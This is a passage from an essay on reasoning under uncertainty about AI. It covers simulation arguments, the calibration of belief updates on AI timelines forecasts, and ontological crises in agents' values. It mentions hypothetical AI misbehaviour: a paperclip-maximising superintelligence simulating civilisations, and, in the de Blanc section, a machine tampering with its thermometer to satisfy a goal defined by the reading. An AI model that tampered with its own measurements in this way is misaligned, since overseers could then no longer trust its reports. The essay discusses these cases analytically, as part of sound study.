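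So the same credence of 30% can support opposite decisions. To accept Tomasik's calculation, she has to treat herself as choosing for all her copies, a disputed idea in decision theory. She also has to assume that the people her copies help are conscious, although a simulation that uses little computing power might leave most of them out. The result also depends almost entirely on the figure of a million, for which she has no evidence, so the argument looks a lot like Pascal's mugging. Still, this is the best case for letting the simulation argument change a real decision, and someone who already divides her efforts between present and future people might reasonably shift a little effort towards present people.

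Saad reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks the chance that someone will shut our simulation down is a neglected catastrophic risk, and that it weakens the case for longtermist work whether or not people can reduce it. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, by the philosopher Preston Greene, warns that running ancestor simulations or doing experiments to find out whether we are in a simulation could trigger a shutdown. Nobody can run ancestor simulations at present, so avoiding them requires no sacrifice. It is harder to decide whether to avoid the experiments, because no one knows how simulators would react, and they might just as well be waiting for someone to try one.

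In his 2001 essay *How to Live in a Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson advised people who might be living in a simulation to care less about others, live more for today, try to take part in important events, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy. This makes sense only if simulators want entertainment and will keep the most amusing characters running. Caring less about others is the worst of this advice, because it relies on a guess that many of them aren't conscious, and they will suffer if the guess is wrong. Chalmers argues that the problems of people in simulations are as real as anyone else's.

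Carlsmith says he would feel very bad if his writing on simulations made anyone less altruistic, less stable or less responsible. He thinks there is a case for acting as one would want an unsimulated person to act, because someone who really is unsimulated, and living at an early and influential moment in history, can do an unusual amount of good. He still thinks the question is worth taking seriously, and finds it odd to ignore an argument about the nature of reality until it affects everyday decisions such as buying groceries.

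### The paperclip maximiser's simulation

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligent AI that turns everything it can reach into some pointless product. According to *Our Reality*, an online essay from 2025, we probably live in a simulation run by such an AI. The AI expects to meet rivals as it spreads through space, so it simulates many evolved species to see what kinds of superintelligence they build. This would explain why we seem to live just before superintelligent AI arrives, and even why the reader is so interested in it.

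It is a clever story and a good one to practise on, because it has several links. The figures here are only illustrative, and each assumes that the links above it hold:

- Evolved species often create paperclip maximisers: 50%.
- These AIs expect to meet rivals and can't predict them from theory alone: 40%.
- They simulate whole civilisations instead of using something cheaper: 20%.
- The people in those simulations are conscious: 50%.
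- Such people outnumber everyone else with experiences like ours: 50%.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 1%. Someone who gave every link 90% would still reach only 59%. The third link looks especially weak. As one commenter points out, engineers don't simulate aircraft molecule by molecule, and an AI predicting other AIs could probably leave out details such as butterflies, and perhaps consciousness.

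Multiplying the probabilities of the links can also mislead, because almost any true story looks improbable if a critic divides it into enough links. Another commenter notes that an AI with good values would also want to know about its rivals, so most of the conclusion could hold even if the first link fails. The broader claim that *some* AI is simulating us to study its rivals is therefore more probable than the story about paperclips.

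One reader found the story far more convincing than any earlier simulation argument because it gave a motive for running the simulation. A motive that nobody had thought of can reasonably raise the probability that we are in some kind of simulation. But the detailed story can't be more probable than that general claim, however vivid it is.

The essay offers nearly twenty considerations in support, and some of them conflict. It counts the world's complexity as a sign of an accurate simulation and the simplicity of physics as a sign of an efficient one, though it notes that the second point weakens the first. It also predicts glitches, but only where they won't affect the development of AI, so someone working at OpenAI would be less likely to notice one than someone working at a malaria charity. Its main prediction is that the simulation will end or reset once humans either lose control to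 a superintelligence or ensure that they never build one, so nobody would be left to check whether it was right.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had posted a similar idea. He replied that he doesn't take it very seriously because it is "a big pile of assumptions" and he distrusts anthropic reasoning. He added that such a simulation would be most useful if it copied real physics, in which case people should do much the same things whether or not they are in it.

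Other commenters tried to draw practical conclusions. One proposed pausing AI development for a limited time, because the simulator would have to keep the world running while waiting for the pause to end. Another began to worry that the simulator would switch everyone off even if humans built a safe AI. The essay suggests that the simulation might end if humans guaranteed they would build only one kind of superintelligence. Someone deciding whether to support a pause can therefore find some reason in the story to fear every outcome, so she will have to decide on the same grounds as someone who has never heard it.

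## How much beliefs about the future of AI should move

Someone who sets simulations aside still has to decide what to do about AI, and that depends partly on when very capable systems will arrive. Forecasts of this keep changing. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave even odds that AI would be able to take over all the research at an AI company before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November he and all his co-authors thought this would probably happen in 2027. A reader whose estimate jumped with theirs may have responded properly to new evidence or overreacted. She can partly work out which without knowing when the AI will arrive.

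### Changes of mind that a person can foresee

As in the earlier example of an AI system sitting a hard test, a rational person's possible future credences must average out to her present one. Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that she can still predict which way her credence will probably move, although people often think the averaging rule prevents this. Suppose she is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will tell her. She can be 99% sure that her credence will rise, but it can rise by only one percentage point, which is balanced by the 1% chance that it falls by 99.

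Carlsmith's example about AI has the same form. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence now should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

She will probably move up to 50%, with a one in five chance of dropping to 10%. She can't consistently say 10% today if she thinks there is a four in five chance that she will say 50% later.

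The rule also limits large rises. A person should think there is at most a 1/x chance that her credence will grow to x times its current size. If someone at 1% thought she had a 20% chance of one day reaching 10%, that possibility alone would justify a credence of 2%. Someone else might put the risk at 0.1% and say she would move to 1% if a leading journal published the case for it. To be consistent, she must think there is at most a 10% chance that such a paper will appear. If she thinks it is more likely than that, she should raise her credence now.

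People should usually expect evidence to move them closer to what they already think is true. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore mostly expect to worry less as the years pass, and Carlsmith treats steadily growing worry in such a person as a red flag. He gives an exception from the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. Most likely she will see no sign, and her estimate of that risk will rise to 10%, although she still expects to survive.

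Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and will probably turn out fine can be in the same position. With each year that progress doesn't stall, she may reasonably worry more. But the missing sign raises the estimate of the woman in the boat only from 8% to 10%. If her estimate rises to 50%, either she has learned something else or it was never really 8%.

### When gut feelings catch up

Carlsmith suspects that his own growing worry was partly a mistake of this kind. He had long expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used the models of early 2023. He had spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured talking to a clever version of it. He thinks people know many things about the future in the abstract and take them in only when they see them up close. Young men going to war might have said, if asked, that the trenches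 would be horrible, and the trenches still shocked them. This is why people can often foresee that their gut feelings will shift.

In one of his examples, a friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and Carlsmith agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 AI agents into an environment like the game *The Sims*, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was in a simulation. But he would already have given a very high probability to someone running such an experiment, so learning that someone had should barely have changed his view.

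Failing to consider how one will react in the future can also distort a published estimate. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these implied a risk of about 8% if such AI were built. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. If he had expected to put the risk at 20% at that point, for example, a consistent estimate in 2021 would have been 13% (65% of 20%). He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

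The remedy is to pick a likely development early, imagine in some detail that it has happened, ask what one would then believe, and work back to a credence for today. This makes sense only for someone who trusts her future judgement. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate at home. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have more data, and he would also defer to his future self if he turned out to be calmer. Such trust is reasonable where the future self will have learned something, but less so where the possibility will only feel more vivid, as on the plane and, to some extent, at an impressive product launch.

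None of this is a reason to correct an estimate slowly once it looks wrong. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should follow Carlsmith's advice and just say "oops", rather than settle for 1% to make her record look consistent.

### Measuring belief movement

Since a consistent person can foresee the direction of a change, a run of changes in one direction doesn't prove that she is overreacting. The total amount of change is a better test. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence over time. They measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. They prove that if someone updates by Bayes' rule, her expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. If she will eventually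 learn the answer, her expected movement from a credence of p is therefore p(1 − p).

For example, before the first of two coin tosses, an observer's credence that both coins will land heads is 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16.

| First toss | Second toss | Her credence | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads | Tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails | Heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
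| Tails | Tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and the average movement is 3/16.

The proof is that when a credence goes from a to b, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2a − 1)(a − b), which averages zero because b equals a on average. If a is above 50%, the difference is positive whenever the credence falls, so people who show too much movement on this test tend to become fairly confident and then slide back towards 50%.

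Now suppose someone's credence that AI will automate AI research by 2030 goes from 50% to 70%, 40%, 80% and back to 50% over a year. Her movement is

0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.38

Her uncertainty is 0.25 both before and after her four large changes in belief, so the reduction is zero.

This suggests that she may be overreacting but doesn't prove it, because the two quantities have to be equal only on average. When she learns the answer, the step from 50% to certainty will add another 0.25, for a total of 0.63 against an expected 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.69. A more complicated proof lowers that limit to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is near 1.31, which is still more than twice her total.

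However, these limits allow for even the strangest sequences of evidence. In their simulations, if the evidence is a long series of independent hints, each right three times out of four, the 5% mark is about 0.65, and she has almost reached it. So how suspicious her path looks depends on what kind of news she was getting. Some kinds make a rational person go back and forth. In one of their examples, two politicians take turns campaigning, and the first to make a gaffe loses the election. If the chance of a gaffe is one in four each turn, an observer's credence that a given politician will win swings between 43% and 57% until one of them makes a gaffe.

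Swings in credence without any news are harder to justify. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe sounds oddly specific. A commenter on his essay calculates that someone at 20% can have at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and someone at 30% at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of rising and falling back ten times is therefore below half a percent. Grace suggests that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, the changes are mostly noise, and an average over several weeks is a better guide to a person's credence than any single day's figure.

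Many belief paths together provide much stronger evidence than one. Augenblick and Rabin looked at forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found that beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news every day sees mostly weak signals, so she should probably react less to the daily news and be ready to update more on a rare strong result.

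A person can pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who starts with a foolish prior and updates it correctly will pass, and so will someone who never sees half the evidence.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts, but their milestones differ, so it is easy to misread a change of question as a change of mind:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
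- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves very rapidly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that, by the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for that takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028. He still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecast can have a long tail of later dates.

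Progress was at first slower than in the scenario, at roughly 65% of the predicted pace according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The forecasts nevertheless shifted to earlier dates during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave his median as November 2027.

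The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The first forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a long pause wouldn't prove it wrong.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a multiplier that high by November had less than a 4% chance.

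A surprise of that size is a good reason for a large update. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a major update is probably wise but shows that the person updating made a mistake earlier. He adds that six weeks before, an Anthropic document had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and he is right that people should have taken that into account at the time. But about one in 25 of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 4% chance will still happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that her model was bad.

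There are also reasons for beliefs to move less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

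A reader can easily count this evidence more than once. If she reads the report, three alarmed essays about it and a revised forecast based on it, she has still seen only one investigation of one company. The November forecast draws on several methods, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But some of them extrapolate Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it seems.

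Suppose her credence in a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 was 20% and, after allowing for flaws in the report, she thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if that forecast is true as if it is false. Her credence rises to 43%, and her uncertainty from 0.16 to about 0.245. This is allowed, because uncertainty has to fall only on average. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecasts for Automated Coder, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said that it should in expectation, but that uncertainty "could easily go up".

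Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't work on Kokotajlo's medians. It works for credences in a yes-or-no claim because they always lie between 0 and 1. An expected year has no such limits, and a rational person's could swing hugely if some possible dates are extremely remote. Anyone who wants to check herself can record, every few months, her probability that the same event, defined the same way, will happen by the same date.

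It also helps to record which expectations failed. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does this well in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times longer when the results were easy to check than on METR's standard tests. The ratio was about 20, and he identifies the earlier post that contains the error. By contrast, a forecaster commenting on the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between two of its authors, then rechecked his numbers and moved towards slightly longer timelines. He had received no new evidence about AI, and he admits that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

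### When informed people disagree by decades

In August the three authors of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave these dates for Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
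| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They work together and share a model, yet their 90% dates span 40 years. Researchers with less in common can differ for deeper reasons. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thinks machine learning researchers disagree mainly because they differ in how far they trust abstract arguments to support strong conclusions without more direct data. Another year of reading arguments may do little to resolve that difference.

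An outsider might average the experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert gives 80% to some milestone by 2030 and another gives 10%, for an average of 45%. If the milestone arrives, the experts' squared errors are 0.04 and 0.81, which average 0.425, while the squared error of the 45% forecast is about 0.30. If it doesn't arrive, the figures are 0.325 and about 0.20. By this measure, the average forecast always does better than picking one of the two at random, which is a good argument for averaging if the outsider can't tell which expert is better.

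But the result depends on whom she includes, and ten forecasters who all rely on the same report shouldn't count as ten independent opinions. Averaging can also move her estimate too little. If two people both start at 50% and each reaches 80% from entirely separate evidence, the combined evidence supports 94%. She should also average probabilities rather than years, because the midpoint between medians of 2029 and 2050 is about 2040, which both forecasters might think an unlikely year.

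She could instead keep her own model. Then she knows why she believes what she does, and which observation would change her mind. An average is also only as good as the independent thinking behind it, so somebody has to do that thinking. But a model can be badly wrong in ways its maker doesn't notice, as the AI Futures team found in November. And many people who say they are sticking to their own model have only an impression, which they can't check.

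Kokotajlo's August forecast shows a sensible compromise. In a simplified version of the model, he starts from the estimate that AI makes programmers twice as fast, and expects Automated Coder when it makes them 20 times as fast. He assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, and growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested 3.6 months per doubling, which would put the milestone in late 2027. He used five months, partly in deference to two researchers he respects, which moves it to May 2028. Because he deferred on one input rather than on the final date, he can see what the deference changed and undo it if new data support the faster rate.

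The remaining option is a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%. This is more candid than a precise figure that someone has more or less made up. She can update the range by updating both ends. For example, evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would turn 10% to 80% into 25% to 92%. But if her range includes every probability between 0% and 100%, she will learn nothing from evidence short of proof, because the range will stay the same. A wide range can also become an excuse for putting off every decision.

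For most outsiders, the best single estimate is a rough average of the forecasts, with a range around it for testing decisions. Someone who works on forecasting should build a model and publish its result separately from her overall view, so that others can tell how much of her forecast is based on her own evidence. Neither needs to settle the disagreement before acting if the same plan does well at both ends of the range.

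### A plan for short and long timelines

Consider a software engineer of 30 who wants to work on AI risk. Her probability that AI will transform most work before 2030 is somewhere between 10% and 80%, and for simplicity the alternative is that nothing of the kind happens before 2050. She has three plans. She could cash in her pension and live on it while she does unpaid research. She could start a six-year doctorate. Or she could take a paid job testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, keep paying into her pension, and reconsider every six months. These scores for how well each plan would turn out are invented:

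| Plan | Transformation before 2030 | No transformation before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the pension | 10 | −5 |
| Six-year doctorate | 1 | 10 |
| Paid testing job | 8 | 8 |

With these scores, the job has the highest expected value at any probability from about 22% to 87%. At 10% the doctorate is better, but only by 9.1 to 8. At 80% the job beats cashing in the pension by 8 to 7, and the doctorate scores 2.8. So she can take the job without deciding which forecasters are right.

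The job is a good choice in both cases because it produces something useful this year and requires her to give up little that she can't recover. If progress stalls, she can begin the doctorate at 33 with a salary's worth of savings and some practical experience. If AI advances as fast as forecast in November, she is already doing relevant work. Carlsmith, who worries about people using up their resources in an "emergency" mode, would presumably also prefer the job to cashing in the pension.

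Her six-monthly reviews work best if she decides beforehand what would change the plan. She might write down that she will apply for the doctorate if her probability for 2030 falls below 20%, and list the results that would lower it that far, such as two years without much improvement on long research tasks. She wouldn't list a frightening essay that contains no new results.

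## What happens to values when the picture of the world changes

When the engineer scores her three plans, she assumes that she will judge outcomes the same way whatever she learns. A forecast changes only how likely she thinks each outcome is, but a new theory of what the world consists of could be harder to reconcile with her values, because it might not include the things she was trying to protect.

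An ontological crisis occurs when goals are defined in terms that a new picture of the world no longer contains. The phrase comes from work on artificial agents. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It starts with classical physics and defines its goal by the movement of atoms. Then it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined. The machine now predicts the world better, but it can't work out how good any outcome is.

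The machine's programmers could avoid the problem by defining its goal as a certain thermometer reading, since it has the same sensors whichever theory it uses. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the temperature itself, and a machine whose goal is only the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

### Translating goals into a new model

De Blanc's solution is to compare how the two models behave. Each model has a list of possible states, rules for how each action moves the agent between them, and rules for what the agent senses in each one. A translation, φ, gives the probability that a state in the new model corresponds to each state in the old one. The agent can then value a new state by averaging over the old ones:

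new value of s = Σ (probability that s corresponds to t) × (old value of t), summed over every old state t

To choose φ, de Blanc also needs a translation in the other direction, written here as ψ. He tests the pair by taking a state in the new model, translating it into the old one, letting the old model predict the result of an action, and translating that prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. He runs the same test in reverse and also compares what the models predict the agent will sense. With T for the rules of movement under action x, A for the rules of sensing, 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the best translations minimise

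Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all the starting states. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero when the two match. If an action has only one possible result, its contribution is −ln q, where q is the probability of that result in the translated prediction.

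De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of his program was:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
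| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would have wanted.

The match is imperfect because crossing the old corridor takes three moves and crossing the new one takes four. A step to the right from the middle square always leads to square 4. The translated prediction assigns that result a probability of only about 36%, and assigns about 50% to the agent having already reached the right end. This prediction adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total.

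That makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end. But suppose its programmers had given a value of 10 to the third of the four squares and nothing to the rest. The translation makes new square 4 worth 10 and the middle square worth about 5. The old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. If the programmers cared about the distance from the left, the middle square should be worth 10 and square 4 nothing. If they cared about the distance from the right, square 4 should be worth 10 and the middle square nothing. They never had to decide, because in a corridor of four squares both goals lead to the same square. The middle square gets about half the value only because the corridor is symmetrical, so its value is no evidence of what they wanted.

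De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this simple kind, takes too much computation for large ones, and can produce different translations depending on where it starts. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) says that descriptions of such crises usually involve cases where what people would want is fairly obvious. The corridor is one of those cases, so the method's sensible answer there is weak evidence that it would do well in a difficult one.

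### Robots, apples and people

In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), the writer Wei Dai applies the idea to people. He describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's everyday picture of the world with particle physics. The part of its program that evaluates outcomes is written to take a list of objects such as coins, so it crashes when it gets a list of particles.

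De Blanc's agent has a definite value for every state, but people have no such list and probably nothing as tidy. Dai thinks their values depend on a rough model of the world that contains oneself, other people and mere matter. That model makes it easy to be selfish, because one item is marked as oneself, and to care about pain, because each person has a certain amount of it. Physics contains no such marks or amounts, and nobody knows exactly which movements of particles constitute pain.

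One commenter objects that learning about atoms has never made it hard for him to eat apples. Dai's own explanation is that people keep their everyday model and consult physics only when they need it, which he considers rather clever. He doubts this will still work if minds can copy themselves or merge. Another commenter imagines someone who believes everyone's views should count equally, until one voter makes a huge number of copies of himself. "One vote for each mind" and "one vote for each person born" used to pick out the same voters, much as the two distances used to pick out the same square.

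Another, more general reply to Dai is that a person's values were already about physical things before she had heard of atoms. Light from an apple reaches her eyes, her brain forms the idea of an apple, and she values what she sees. That chain begins in the physical world. This reply seems right for apples and for most pain. It helps less with the voter's copies, because there her existing habits of judgement give no clear answer.

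Another comment under the essay distinguishes between discovering that something isn't fundamental and discovering that it isn't real. Apples turned out not to be fundamental, whereas a person who stops believing in God decides that God isn't real. A glossary entry on the forum LessWrong treats this loss of belief as a clear example of an ontological crisis. Dai disagrees, because removing the gods from a world of gods, people and matter leaves the people and matter unchanged. A commenter replied that someone who derives every duty from God's wishes would then have no duties. Dai doubted that anyone really lives like that, because believers often break what they take to be God's commands and so must care about other things too.

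He is probably right that the caring survives, but people may not know this in advance. One of his readers became depressed and could see no point in existing. After about two weeks, the reader traced this to having given up the belief that the universe has a meaning. He decided that he cares about things because his genes and brain happen to make him someone who cares, and he reports that he now loves life. This is only one person's story, but it shows that someone can keep his values and still suffer badly while he looks for a new way to explain them.

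Dai takes nihilism more seriously than most of his readers do. Evolution put people's everyday models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate their values into a truer picture. A commenter answers that people are more likely to find too many acceptable translations than none. The corridor example fits this answer, since either reading of the third square would have given the agent a goal. Choosing between two reasonable goals is uncomfortable for anyone who wants morality to have exactly one answer, but it is a much less serious problem than having no goals.

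### Salamon's list of confusions

Anna Salamon is a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. She describes its work partly as an attempt to build a bridge between common sense and "Singularity scenarios", in which AI quickly surpasses people and remakes the world. Over 12 years, according to Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, she had talked with "small hundreds of people" who were coming to take such scenarios seriously. Her guess is that this is often even more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. In a comment under the essay she lists confusions she has met several times each, including these:

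- **Rest and money:** whether it is acceptable to spend anything on oneself, or whether everything has to go towards influencing the future.
- **Friends:** how to enjoy their company. Someone goes to the beach with friends because her to-do list says it will prevent burnout, and their talk sounds to her like meaningless noise.
- **Ordinary morality:** whether common-sense rules still hold when the stakes are so high.
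- **The distant future:** whether people are allowed to want themselves and their friends to stay alive, and whether a future too large to picture is therefore meaningless.
- **Other strange ideas:** whether to get lost in "simulations / anthropics" until everyday events become confusing, or to start believing random mystical claims as well.

This list is good evidence that such reactions happen, but it comes from one observer's experience and can't show how common they are. People who discuss the Singularity with a cofounder of CFAR are hardly a random sample, and she gives no matching count of people who lost a religion. She also says that no single one of these confusions affects most people who encounter such scenarios, and that people who have them at first often get over them.

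Few of these destabilising ideas are ontological crises in de Blanc's sense. Someone who comes to expect very powerful AI by 2030 still has friends, promises and tiredness in her picture of the world, and still knows what those words mean. Her terms become much harder to apply only when she considers what to do with a whole universe, or strange new kinds of mind.

Salamon's explanation for many of the other cases is the bucket error, which means treating several separate questions as one, so that a new answer to the first seems to force answers to the rest. LessWrong's *Bucket errors* gives the example of a child who wants to be a writer and refuses to believe that they have made a spelling mistake. The child's reasoning runs roughly like this:

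1. I misspelled a word.
2. If I misspell words, I can't become a writer.
3. So I can't become a writer.

The child mistakenly believes that writers never misspell anything, and can't bear the conclusion, so the child denies having misspelled the word despite having done so. A bucket error like this can make a person dogmatic, but it can also make a person volatile if she accepts the conclusion. In Salamon's example, someone losing her religion learns that Jehovah is a poor explanation of the fossil record, and decides that she is no longer allowed to treat her friends' lives and choices as real and meaningful.

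The idea is plausible but untested. CFAR's handbook, in a chapter also called *Bucket errors*, says that the idea came from CFAR's staff and "has no formal research behind it", though it resonated with most of the people they had taught. It is also easy to misuse, because some questions really are connected. Whether AI will transform most work before 2030 matters a great deal to someone considering a six-year doctorate, and calling that worry a bucket error would just avoid an unwelcome conclusion. The same forecast has much less bearing on whether it is all right for her to enjoy a day at the beach.

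### Other explanations for the same confusions

Several people who replied to Salamon recognised the confusions but explained them differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the experience is closer to gaining a faith than to losing one. It would be odd for someone who had stopped believing in God to wonder whether she could justify buying hot cocoa, but much less odd for someone who had started believing to feel that she had to give it up. On his view, the newcomer still has her old reasons for doing things, but she has found something so important, and so open to her influence, that they seem trivial by comparison.

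Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, replied that it does feel like losing a faith, the belief that society is competent enough to keep people safe. "The power that 'made things okay' is gone from the world", he writes. As a student he spent time only with people who shared his worries, even when he didn't much like their company. For about six months he began each conversation by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and trying to rank them by usefulness, which put people off. On his 20th birthday he gave ten friends a half-hour presentation on his life plan, and noticed a week later that he had explained how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. He regards all this as a passing phase, which eased as he grew more confident in his own thinking and realised that his future didn't depend on good grades. He considers the overall effect on his life strongly positive.

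Kaj Sotala experienced most of the confusions himself, and traces them to feelings of guilt and worthlessness he already had. More than once, when a severely depressed friend relied on him for help, he reasoned in the same way, asking what right he had to rest when someone else was so much worse off. Rejecting some of the moral theory behind this reasoning helped, but he recovered more fully only when he dealt with the feelings. He suspects that the ideas would have affected him much less without those feelings.

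These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. If Sotala's is right for a particular person, she should find the same guilt in parts of her life that have nothing to do with AI, as he did. Mowshowitz's fits the worries about rest and money well, but fits despair about the future less well, since he says new believers seldom have trouble knowing why to get up in the morning. Pace's fits people who are still afraid after they have separated all their questions, because clear thinking can't restore a protection that was never there. Salamon adds that the scenarios can disorient people simply by being unfamiliar, apart from the "reality-masking puzzles" of her title, in which people learn to hide things from themselves.

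Nobody in the discussion has data that would decide between these accounts, but a person can still check her own case. If she feels that she has no right to rest, she can ask when she first felt that way. If it was long before she heard of AI risk, a better argument about AI will probably not be enough to change the feeling.

### Whether a simulated life keeps its value

The simulation hypothesis seems more likely to cause a real ontological crisis, because it concerns everything a person values at once. Whether it does depends on whether things in a simulation are unreal or merely not fundamental.

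*The Simulation Hypothesis*, by Chalmers, argues that objects in a simulation are real but not fundamental. He compares them with colours. Science has not found the simple quality of redness that seems to cover an apple's skin, but apples are still red because they have whatever physical property plays the role of redness. In the same way, if something made of bits does everything a table does, it is a table.

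Chalmers's approach resembles de Blanc's, since both carry old terms over to whatever behaves the same way. In a perfect simulation the match would be exact, with nothing like the middle square left over. Chalmers (2024) therefore argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that life there could be "roughly as good" as life outside. He says "roughly" because an unsimulated world might gain a little value from being natural or fundamental.

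The philosopher Terry Horgan rejects the first step. He thinks a brain in a vat would be wrong about most of its surroundings, because nothing around it would have the spatial properties it experiences. Chalmers replies that people experience space as absolute and Euclidean, though according to modern physics it is neither. A basketball player can still be over six feet tall, so it is hard to see why a digital kind of space would prevent that.

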